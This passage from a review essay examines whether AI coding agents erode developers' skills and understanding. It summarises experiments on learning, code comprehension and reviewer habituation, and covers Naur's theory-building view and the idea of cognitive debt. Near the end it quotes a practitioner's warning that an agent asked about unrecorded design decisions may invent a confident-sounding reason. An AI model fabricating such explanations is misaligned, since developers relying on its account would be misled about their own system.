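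Core developers also reviewed agents' work more thoroughly, leaving a median of 3.6 comments per request, compared with 2.0 for peripheral developers. But these figures cover only requests that received comments, and 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted requests did. Developers accepted about three-quarters of the agents' requests without changing the code. Peripheral developers merged 19.1% without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers.

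Newcomers to a project usually start as peripheral developers, though peripheral developers are not necessarily junior. Many newcomers now give agents the small fixes that would have helped them learn the code.

The second premise is therefore partly right. Agents now do much of the reading, tracing and trial and error that small tasks used to involve, and some juniors no longer get those tasks at all. Experienced engineers still make most of the design decisions, at least in systems they know, so the loss would fall mostly on people who have not yet acquired judgement.

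### Whether experienced engineers lose skill

Seniors who make the decisions but leave the coding to agents could still lose skill through lack of practice. If they became complacent, they might put in less effort, test less or review less carefully. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examines such changes by following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began to work with agents, alongside a control group of 228 developers from repositories without agent activity. Awan subtracted the control group's change from the agent users' change to remove the effect of general trends in software development.

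Coding effort did not fall among the agent users. Their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and their testing improved slightly. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the control group, so Awan attributes these changes to wider changes in software development.

These results count against the idea that agents make developers lazy, but they are weaker evidence about skill. An agent can write a long description and extra tests, so neither necessarily reflects the developer's own effort. An engineer can also stay just as active while losing the ability to work alone. Developers in the control group, whose repositories show no visible agent activity, may still use AI privately. If AI use made reviews less strict in both groups, the comparison would understate the effect.

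*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code became similarly less strict. As they gained experience with it, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The change was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which suggests habit. But the agents also improved during the study, so reviewers may have been right to trust them more. Reviews also became looser in Awan's control group, where there was no visible agent activity, which is another reason to doubt that explanation. Whatever the cause, juniors lose feedback when reviewers write fewer comments.

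Medicine offers better measurements of skill itself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared procedures that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

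The fall of six percentage points is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. But the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season may explain some of the fall. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

A later Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, not a significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI, but showed no significant gain after they stopped.

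Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Polish decline may therefore have been a lapse of attention that would end once the doctors stopped using AI. The two studies also contradict each other less than they seem to, because the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a modest decline, although the studies counted different kinds of growths.

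Code review is the nearest software equivalent to colonoscopy. Engineers reviewing code also look for occasional faults and may become less alert if a tool usually finds them. The comparison fits architectural judgement less well because engineers make large design decisions far less often than doctors perform colonoscopies.

Research on pilots bears more directly on the worry about judgement. Yu and Moon cite a 2013 alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. They also cite a 2014 study in which Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds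 wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

By analogy with pilots, engineers might remember how to write code but lose track of how their system works, especially if they stop paying attention while the agent is busy. One junior in *From Junior to Senior* admitted to going on Instagram while waiting. But pilots must be able to take over within seconds, and airlines regularly test them in simulators. Engineers usually have more time to work out what has gone wrong, and few employers test whether they can still do it without AI.

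No published study seems to have measured skill decay in senior engineers by testing them without AI before and after a long period of working with agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, has a section on skill atrophy, but the trial it describes there measured skill formation, by testing how well engineers, most of them junior, had learned an unfamiliar library.

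Senior engineers' own accounts would not reliably show whether their skills have declined. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) explains that people may be unaware of how much skill they have lost, and that they often play it down. Skills also last longer when people have practised them long after first mastering them. Engineers who wrote code for twenty years before agents arrived may therefore lose their skills slowly, and a study lasting a few months could easily miss the decline.

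## What developers learn when AI writes the code

Skill formation is easier to test than skill decay, and researchers have tested it in several experiments. People usually produce better work while they have AI, but their later performance without it ranges from clearly worse to clearly better.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, the lasting change that carries over to new problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) expresses learning as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI before a period of using it and K₁ is what they can do without AI afterwards. The formula does not include the quality of the work produced with AI. A junior who fixes ten bugs with an agent has performed well, but has learned only if they are now better at fixing new bugs without it.

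AI can improve people's performance while reducing how much they learn. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, some of whom were given GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chat assistant did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A third group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably different. The students with the ordinary assistant probably learned less because it gave them complete answers.

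One explanation is cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do part of one's thinking. A shopping list is a harmless example, because nobody needs to learn the list. But when people do need to learn something, recalling it from memory, checking their own progress and correcting their mistakes help them retain it, even though this slows them down. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. For example, a developer who tries to remember how a function works before looking it up will take longer but will probably remember it better a month later.

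The education researcher Manu Kapur described a related effect called productive failure. Students who first struggle with a problem, and often fail to solve it, can learn more from the explanation that follows than students who get the explanation first. The junior whose time-zone fix worked in January and failed in July had already tried to solve the problem when a colleague explained it, and so had a reason to listen. If an agent had written a correct fix the first time, there would have been no failure for the colleague to explain.

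Some difficulties, though, such as an hour spent looking for a missing bracket, teach a beginner little about design. Fan also cites a trial of 329 students in which those who got only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than those who got direct instructions. A mixture of the two worked best.

### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when they use AI to work with an unfamiliar library. They recruited 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. All 52 had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. With Trio, a program can request a hundred web pages and deal with each as it arrives, instead of waiting for them one by one.

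After a warm-up without AI, the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat window with GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging. They knew beforehand that there would be a quiz, but they had also been instructed to work as fast as they could.

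The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. On the quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). That is a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, so an average person without AI would beat roughly three-quarters of the AI group.

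Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 points is 15.4%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives average scores of 50% and 67% in the text of its summary, but the summary's chart shows about 50% and 65%, which fits the raw points. The gap is therefore probably about 15 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the no-AI group's average score.

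Anthropic also calls the participants "mostly junior". Some may have been junior by job title, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience, although the least experienced group is too small to support much of a conclusion. Even people who had been coding for at least seven years learned less about an unfamiliar library when they used AI.

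The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but it fits what they saw in the screen recordings. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works. For example, if a programmer calls certain functions without the word "await", a warning appears and the function never runs. To fix this, the programmer has to understand when such functions start and finish, which the quiz also tested.

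Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they solved these errors themselves. That is plausible, but this group also spent more time actively writing code, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the AI group no longer had a clear advantage in speed. It did worse on the quiz in both studies. AI may save a lot of time when learners face obstacles that teach nothing about the subject, and less when those obstacles are removed.

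### Six ways of using the assistant

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
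| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people, the first three patterns average 33% and the last three average 69%, which is slightly above the average for people without AI. Half of the AI users therefore seem to have learned no less than people without it.

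But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood concurrent programming would have known which conceptual questions to ask, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The 86% also comes from two people. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to get hints or answers, so their trial is better evidence that the kind of help matters.

The people who relied on AI for debugging were the slowest and scored lowest. They had plenty of difficulty, but they left the diagnosis to the assistant. Participants who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, yet their quiz scores were similar, which suggests that typing is not what teaches people either. This supports Thakur's distinction between typing that only takes time and work that creates understanding.

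### How far the result applies

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand over a whole task, but objects to other parts of the experiment. Goedecke calculates that the AI users were about 25% faster when the participants who retyped code are excluded. This weakens any claim that AI does not save time, but it does not affect the quiz result, since the participants who pasted code scored no better.

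Goedecke also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model. A newer one might have explained Trio better, but it would have made little difference to people who only wanted the code, because GPT-4o could solve both tasks.

The participants used a chat assistant, whereas many developers now use agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because writing a question for a chat assistant at least requires some thought about the problem. Their experiment did not test this prediction. An agent that explained its decisions and asked the developer to choose between them could have the opposite effect.

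Another limitation is that the quiz came straight after the tasks, and knowledge can fade or consolidate later. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students immediately and after 48 hours. They gave computer science students at UNSW Sydney 30 minutes for three introductory C problems, with either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. They analysed the results of 55 students.

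The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for the others. At the end of the session, both groups answered questions about the work without access to their code, and the ChatGPT group scored 41% compared with 53% for the others. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot significantly faster than the other, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with.

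One reason for the gap may be that the ChatGPT users spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes compared with 24. The gap might have been smaller if they had spent the other eight minutes studying their solutions. The questions also mixed general programming concepts with details of each student's own solution, so they partly measured how well students knew one piece of code. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. Writing a new program without help would have been a better test of skill, but Bergh and Vassar did not ask students to do this.

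Longer studies disagree about how AI assistance affects later test scores. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to Fan, the ChatGPT users scored 11 percentage points lower. But Fan also describes a supervised trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

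AI assistance often reduces learning, but not always. Results from beginners' programming courses are also mixed. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), each student had ChatGPT for one of two assignments and then answered questions about the concepts. On one assignment the groups did not differ significantly, and on the other the ChatGPT users did better. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners, in which AI improved the beginners' code without significantly changing what they remembered a week later.

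None of these experiments tested architecture. *Fast and Fleeting* (Mahmoud, Asare and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It studied 21 students who had taken an introductory programming course but no course on software design. The students learned to divide a program into classes, each of which holds some data and the operations on it. They practised on a university information system, with or without ChatGPT, and saw a model answer after each exercise. Then, without help, they had to extend the system to keep track of grades. They had to choose between adding new classes and changing existing ones, which is a small architectural decision.

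Students who used ChatGPT scored significantly higher while they had it. On the extension, which they did without help, their median score was 49%, compared with 66% for the other students. Within about a week, the students also designed an event management system from scratch without help, and the median was 33% for the ChatGPT group and 52% for the others. Both gaps are large, but with about ten people in each group neither was statistically significant, so the results are consistent with anything from no harm to design skills to serious harm.

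Mahmoud and colleagues also report that five of the nine ChatGPT users who completed all the tests fell to a lower grade band between the main practice task and the final test, compared with one of ten in the other group. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the ChatGPT users' practice scores reflected ChatGPT's help. Their scores could fall even if they had learned as much as the other group.

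Even a larger version of this experiment would test only basic architectural judgement, because the students worked from a complete description and nobody had to run the system or work with its design for a year.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

Laboratory experiments last hours, but people take years to become good programmers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise short programming puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess. The study covers 2018 to 2025. Users can use AI freely when practising. The site has prohibited it in contests since September 2024, but does not enforce the rule. Some users also reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants work under supervision without AI.

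Yao starts from a simple model where skill is z = L(e, a), with e the learner's effort and a the use of AI. The model assumes that AI without effort builds no skill, so L(0, a) = 0, and that AI makes each unit of effort more productive. A learner who has AI write solutions gains nothing, while one who has it explain mistakes and then tries again gains more than they would alone. Both can submit equally good code during practice, so the difference in their skill shows only in a contest without AI.

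Yao could not see who used AI, and so inferred it from practice records. People who submit AI-written solutions can be expected to solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into a measure of AI-like practice.

Among 5,283 active users who had not reached the finals, those with more AI-like practice improved less. One standard deviation more of such practice was associated with gaining 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300 for all users. Among 1,407 finalists, there was no clear relationship.

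Results from the ICPC finals suggest the opposite. Yao looked at contestants who had entered their first rated Codeforces contest after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021. Those whose practice had become more AI-like tended to be in teams that solved more problems. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 per team. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already eliminated people who let AI replace their practice, and left those who used it to practise better.

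The explanation fits both results, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive relationship at the finals is based on 67 people and is only borderline significant (p = 0.055). Finalists also have coaches and teammates, which could protect them from the harm that AI does to others.

A bigger problem is that the study may not measure AI use accurately. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, although one would expect it to have done so if AI caused the change. The newer users' advantage in first attempts was largest on fairly hard problems, and they had none on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to succeed. Yao acknowledges that a gradual change in how people practise could explain these patterns. But an inaccurate measure tends to make real effects look smaller, so AI could have helped or harmed people more than these figures suggest.

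Codeforces is also very different from software architecture. Unlike Codeforces contestants, architects rarely get a precisely stated problem or learn almost at once whether their answer is right.

### Why usage data cannot show whether skill is forming

AI companies' records cannot answer the question, as Fan explains, even though they cover millions of conversations and the quiz was taken by 52 people. The records show what people asked and what the AI produced, but not what those people could do alone before (K₀) or afterwards (K₁).

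Suppose two developers ask an agent to add retries to the payment system. One has built such systems for ten years and uses the agent to save an afternoon's work. The other doesn't know that a retry can charge a customer twice. Their requests, the resulting code and the company's records may all be identical. But the first developer is using an existing skill, which Fan calls the stock, and the second still has to develop it.

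Researchers can observe different things in usage records and in experiments, which Fan calls the stock–formation gap. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but mostly in skilled work. Fan found that AI use across 670 American occupations was concentrated in those that require more education. Experiments, unlike usage records, test what people can do alone, but they typically involve between a few dozen and a thousand people, mainly students. Rising output in the records and falling scores in the experiments can therefore both be correct.

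The distinction depends on a person's experience in a particular field, so the same person can fall on both sides of it. The experienced programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were using an existing skill in Python while forming a new one in Trio. A senior engineer who moves to an unfamiliar kind of system is in a similar position.

Even records that classify how people use AI don't show whether they did the thinking themselves. Anthropic sorted 574,740 student conversations and labelled about 47% of them "direct", meaning the student asked for something and received it with little discussion. Some of those students may have handed over their homework, while others may have been checking an answer they had already worked out.

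Fan proposes linking people's AI conversations, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. They would take the tests, which would include unfamiliar problems, before and after a period of AI use and again after a delay. Such a study would probably need thousands of participants, because effects in ordinary use are likely to be smaller than in experiments. Software firms already keep records of their developers' work, but they would have to add the tests.

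### The case that agents speed up experience

All these experiments compare people who do the same tasks. But developers with agents may do more tasks, and different ones. If judgement comes from seeing many designs succeed and fail, a junior who uses agents to try several designs might acquire it sooner.

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, found that some developers already work in this way. In August 2026, they asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they could not do before, and analysed 331 answers. Of these, 45% mainly described doing familiar work faster. Another 37% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12% described new work such as directing agents.

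About a quarter of the developers mentioned work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One who had been limited to the parts of a system that users don't see could now build the whole system. Another had never had time to learn React, a toolkit for web pages, but was now contributing to that kind of work. About 8% described exploring more options. One of them wrote, "I check three or four approaches before committing". That developer used to commit to the first plausible approach, as the students in Feitelson's example tended to do.

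The survey did not measure what anyone could do without AI. The developer who lacked time to learn React may have learned it since, or may no longer need to. Choudhuri and colleagues write that developers first gain reach, "which is not yet understanding". Their question invited people to report benefits, and fewer than one in ten of the developers they contacted replied. The researchers do not say whether juniors and seniors answered differently. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had five years or less in the industry, so most were adding to existing experience.

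Goedecke argues that developers who learn less from each task when they use AI can make up for it by doing more tasks. If they learn 75% as much per task, for example, they break even by doing a third more tasks in the same time (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell short by this measure. They scored about 77% as much as the others and were fast enough to do about 9% more tasks, so they would have learned about 84% as much in the same time (0.77 × 1.09).

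Developers whose agent lets them finish in 40% of the time can do two and a half tasks instead of one, so they learn more overall if they learn more than 40% as much from each. But this assumes that they learn something new each time, and they may learn the same superficial lesson from ten tasks that an agent completes without problems. Quiz scores also reflect what people knew beforehand, so a group that scores 77% as high as another probably learned less than 77% as much. Goedecke does not know whether doing more tasks makes up for learning less from each, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

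Chess offers a more encouraging precedent. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer gave them a strong opponent whenever they wanted one, but they still chose their own moves. A developer would get something similar from an agent that criticised a proposed design, looking for problems such as a shop balance that every payment would lock. An agent that proposed the design would make those choices for the developer.

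Some people do keep what they gain from working with AI. Yao also describes a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before getting it. Call-centre staff see many similar problems and soon find out whether an answer worked. Software faults that appear under heavy traffic are somewhat like this, and a junior who uses agents to build and break many small systems could plausibly learn to recognise them. This practice would help much less with slow failures like Segment's.

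Extra experience may also benefit people unequally. Yao describes a three-month trial in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers AI for drafting and later set them a task without it. The junior lawyers had matched the seniors while using AI, but on the later task only the seniors who had used AI did better than lawyers in the comparison group. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who had never had it, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If the same happens to junior engineers, their managers will not be able to tell from the code they produce with agents which of them are learning.

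## How well developers understand systems that AI helped them build

The learning experiments tested knowledge that people can use on their next project. Developers also know many things that are useful only on their current project, such as why the charging service retries three times or which report depends on the statement code.

### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the main thing programmers produce is their knowledge of the program, which he calls a theory, and that documentation is secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

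In one of Naur's examples, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases they proposed additions that made no use of facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw at once that these patches would ruin the design, and suggested simple alternatives that fitted it. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but all kinds of additions had made it useless.

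According to Naur, someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how a new requirement fits in. Suppose the payment system now has to handle refunds. An engineer could update the shop's balance in the same transaction as the refund, or send the accounts service a message, as the system does for charges. Both versions would pass the tests, but the first would bring back the lock that stopped payments during the sale. The engineer who repaired that failure would notice the problem immediately.

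Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. New programmers can learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, but not from documents alone. If nobody is left to teach them, Naur thinks they would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

The compiler example shows that good documents were not enough for one capable group, but it does not show that they could never be enough. In experiments reviewed by Falessi and colleagues, written reasons helped people respond to changed requirements, which suggests that documents can convey at least part of a theory.

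The example also shows how the theory of a program differs from architectural judgement. The second group may have known how to design a compiler without understanding this one. But the two are connected, because Naur thinks that programmers build better theories if they already know model solutions and principles for structuring complicated systems. An experienced architect should therefore understand an unfamiliar payment system sooner than a beginner.

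### Cognitive debt and its relatives

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to AI. It describes a student team that built software quickly until, in the eighth week, simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

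Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt builds up in people when a team loses its shared understanding faster than it renews it. Intent debt builds up in documents and other records when a team fails to write down its goals, constraints and reasons. If three services each contain their own copy of the retry code, that is technical debt. If nobody wrote down how far the accounts are allowed to lag behind the charges, that is intent debt, and it becomes cognitive debt once nobody remembers.

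Each kind of debt can make the others worse. Newcomers struggle to understand a system when the reasons behind it are not written down. People who do not understand the system make poor changes, which make it even harder to understand. Storey expects AI to help with technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, but expects the other two kinds to grow.

Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team, so one developer's ignorance may not matter if a colleague knows the answer. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, define it for an individual, as understanding a system too little to perform a specific task. A related term, comprehension debt, usually means the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. A developer who generates a script, runs it once and deletes it may have comprehension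 debt but has no cognitive debt, because nobody will need to change the script.

### Finding errors in self-written and generated code

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand code less well if AI wrote it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three small tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages to grades and calculate an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. They did not know that a test of understanding would follow.

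The experimenter then put four errors into each participant's own solutions and five into the unseen code, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The participants had to find the errors without AI or other outside help.

| | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

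The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and participants. People needed about 22% less time per error in code they had written themselves than in code written with AI. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.043), and the true figure could be from about 1% to 38%. The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code is much larger and more certain. People therefore seem to understand code they wrote with a chat assistant a little less well than code they wrote themselves, but far better than code they have not seen before.

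Participants took almost 25 minutes on average to write a solution alone and less than 15 with the AI assistant, though they then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors. They missed 20% of the errors in code written with AI, compared with 11.5% in code they wrote themselves. In a payment system, one missed error can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. That advantage could fade within weeks. Five participants also said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming. Developers may remember errors they have made and corrected for longer than they remember individual lines of code.

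In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find errors if more of their final code came from the AI or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were slower still. This result resembles Shen and Tamkin's finding about people who delegated everything, and it has the same weakness, because participants chose how to work. Those who copied the most may have been less interested in the task or less able to do it.

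The programs were also tiny. Each solution was a single method (a named block of code that does one job), and three participants expected the gap to grow with larger tasks. The assistant was a small model, Qwen3-32B, which ran on the researchers' own computer with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed all ten times. Its users often had to work out what was wrong, which may have taught them something about the code. With a current agent, they might not have needed to examine the code at all.

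### An agent against a limited chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of using an agent with writing code by hand than to a comparison of an agent with an ordinary chat assistant.

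Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. The students with the agent had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions. This gap is large and similar to the one Shen and Tamkin found for an unfamiliar library. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well.

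The students then had 20 minutes to extend their game, for example with a reset button, and this time everyone had the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better than the others. Balepur and colleagues explain that the agent had given these students better code to start from, which made up for their weaker understanding. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension.

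The explanation is plausible, but that last comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. A student who built an accurate game with only a limited chatbot was probably a good programmer who would have been good at extending it too. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the students' scores on a short background quiz, but this only partly corrects for the problem. The direct result is that poor understanding did not stop the agent users from changing the code within an hour or so of writing it.

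### Existing systems

Most professional work involves code that already exists. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add one feature to a 3,818-line sports application without AI, then a similar one with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the feature in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

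Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. This familiarity should have raised their scores, so the comparison may hide some harm from Copilot. Familiarity also accounts for some of the faster work. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, and then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

In the Copilot sessions, students who understood the application better went back from writing code to looking at it about 11 times on average, compared with twice for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. Checking the code may help people understand it, but understanding it may also make it easier to check.

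*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a larger system, an online shop with nearly 250 files. The 21 students had up to two hours to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files in different parts of the system. About half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then had to add a login function without AI or web search. After each task, the students sketched the architecture and answered questions about the details.

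Students without AI scored 0.62 on average and those with AI scored 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups had only 10 and 11 people, so the result is compatible with AI lowering scores by up to about 0.25 or raising them by up to about 0.2. It therefore cannot rule out an effect as large as the one Balepur and colleagues found. Only three students completed the login task, and one of them had used AI for registration.

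Alakmeh and colleagues think this average hides important differences. They sorted the students into three types by how much they relied on AI. Eight were "AI-steered", meaning they let AI do the planning or could not manage without it, and they scored 0.36. The ten who insisted on understanding a change before accepting it scored 0.76, and the three who needed no help scored 0.73.

This sorting is partly circular, because the researchers based it on the students' sketches and answers. Three of the eight AI-steered students had no AI during the study, so using it there cannot explain their low scores. Earlier reliance on AI may have left them with weaker skills, or they may simply have been weaker programmers who would have struggled in any year.

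### What practitioners report

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by practising engineers. These writers say that gaps in understanding go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and become apparent when somebody has to change the system or repair it in a hurry. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who knows the system with "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody does. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust, and teams in which a few people end up with all the difficult work.

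The writers disagree about whether AI is to blame. Some think it amplifies old bad habits, since developers have always copied code they did not understand. Their remedies include keeping changes small enough to review properly, writing down the reasons for decisions, and barring developers from merging code they cannot explain. In another, an agent quizzes developers about new code and blocks the change until they can answer.

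These accounts help explain how a team loses track of its system, but not how often it happens, because people who write about cognitive debt have usually noticed a problem or have a remedy to recommend. The accounts are also not fully independent, since publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey popularized the term in a blog post. Storey co-wrote the review, although it excluded articles that merely repeated her position. The review reports no controlled trials of the remedies.

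*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. This need only have happened once, and it also happened to people who copied answers from websites. Latif and colleagues then watched 14 developers at work and found that seniority made little difference to whether they understood the code. The developers tended to understand code that they had written themselves or that followed their team's shared conventions. A team that makes its agents follow strict conventions may therefore understand its system better than one that lets every agent choose its own style.

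### Asking the agent to explain

Developers who do not understand a piece of code can now ask an agent about it. The agent can read every file, trace a payment from one service to the next, answer follow-up questions and run the program to check its answers. Naur did not consider such a tool when he compared people with documents. In the compiler example, the documentation described the facilities that the second group overlooked, so an agent that had read it might well have pointed them out.

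An agent has more trouble with reasons that nobody recorded, as in the New York case, where shops had already filed their tax reports. It may still produce an explanation, and one engineer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warns that AI will "invent a confident-sounding reason". Even the agent that made a design choice may be unable to explain it later, because its reasoning can disappear when the session ends. Teams can reduce this problem by having agents record their reasons as they work, which would lower the intent debt and help both people and later agents.

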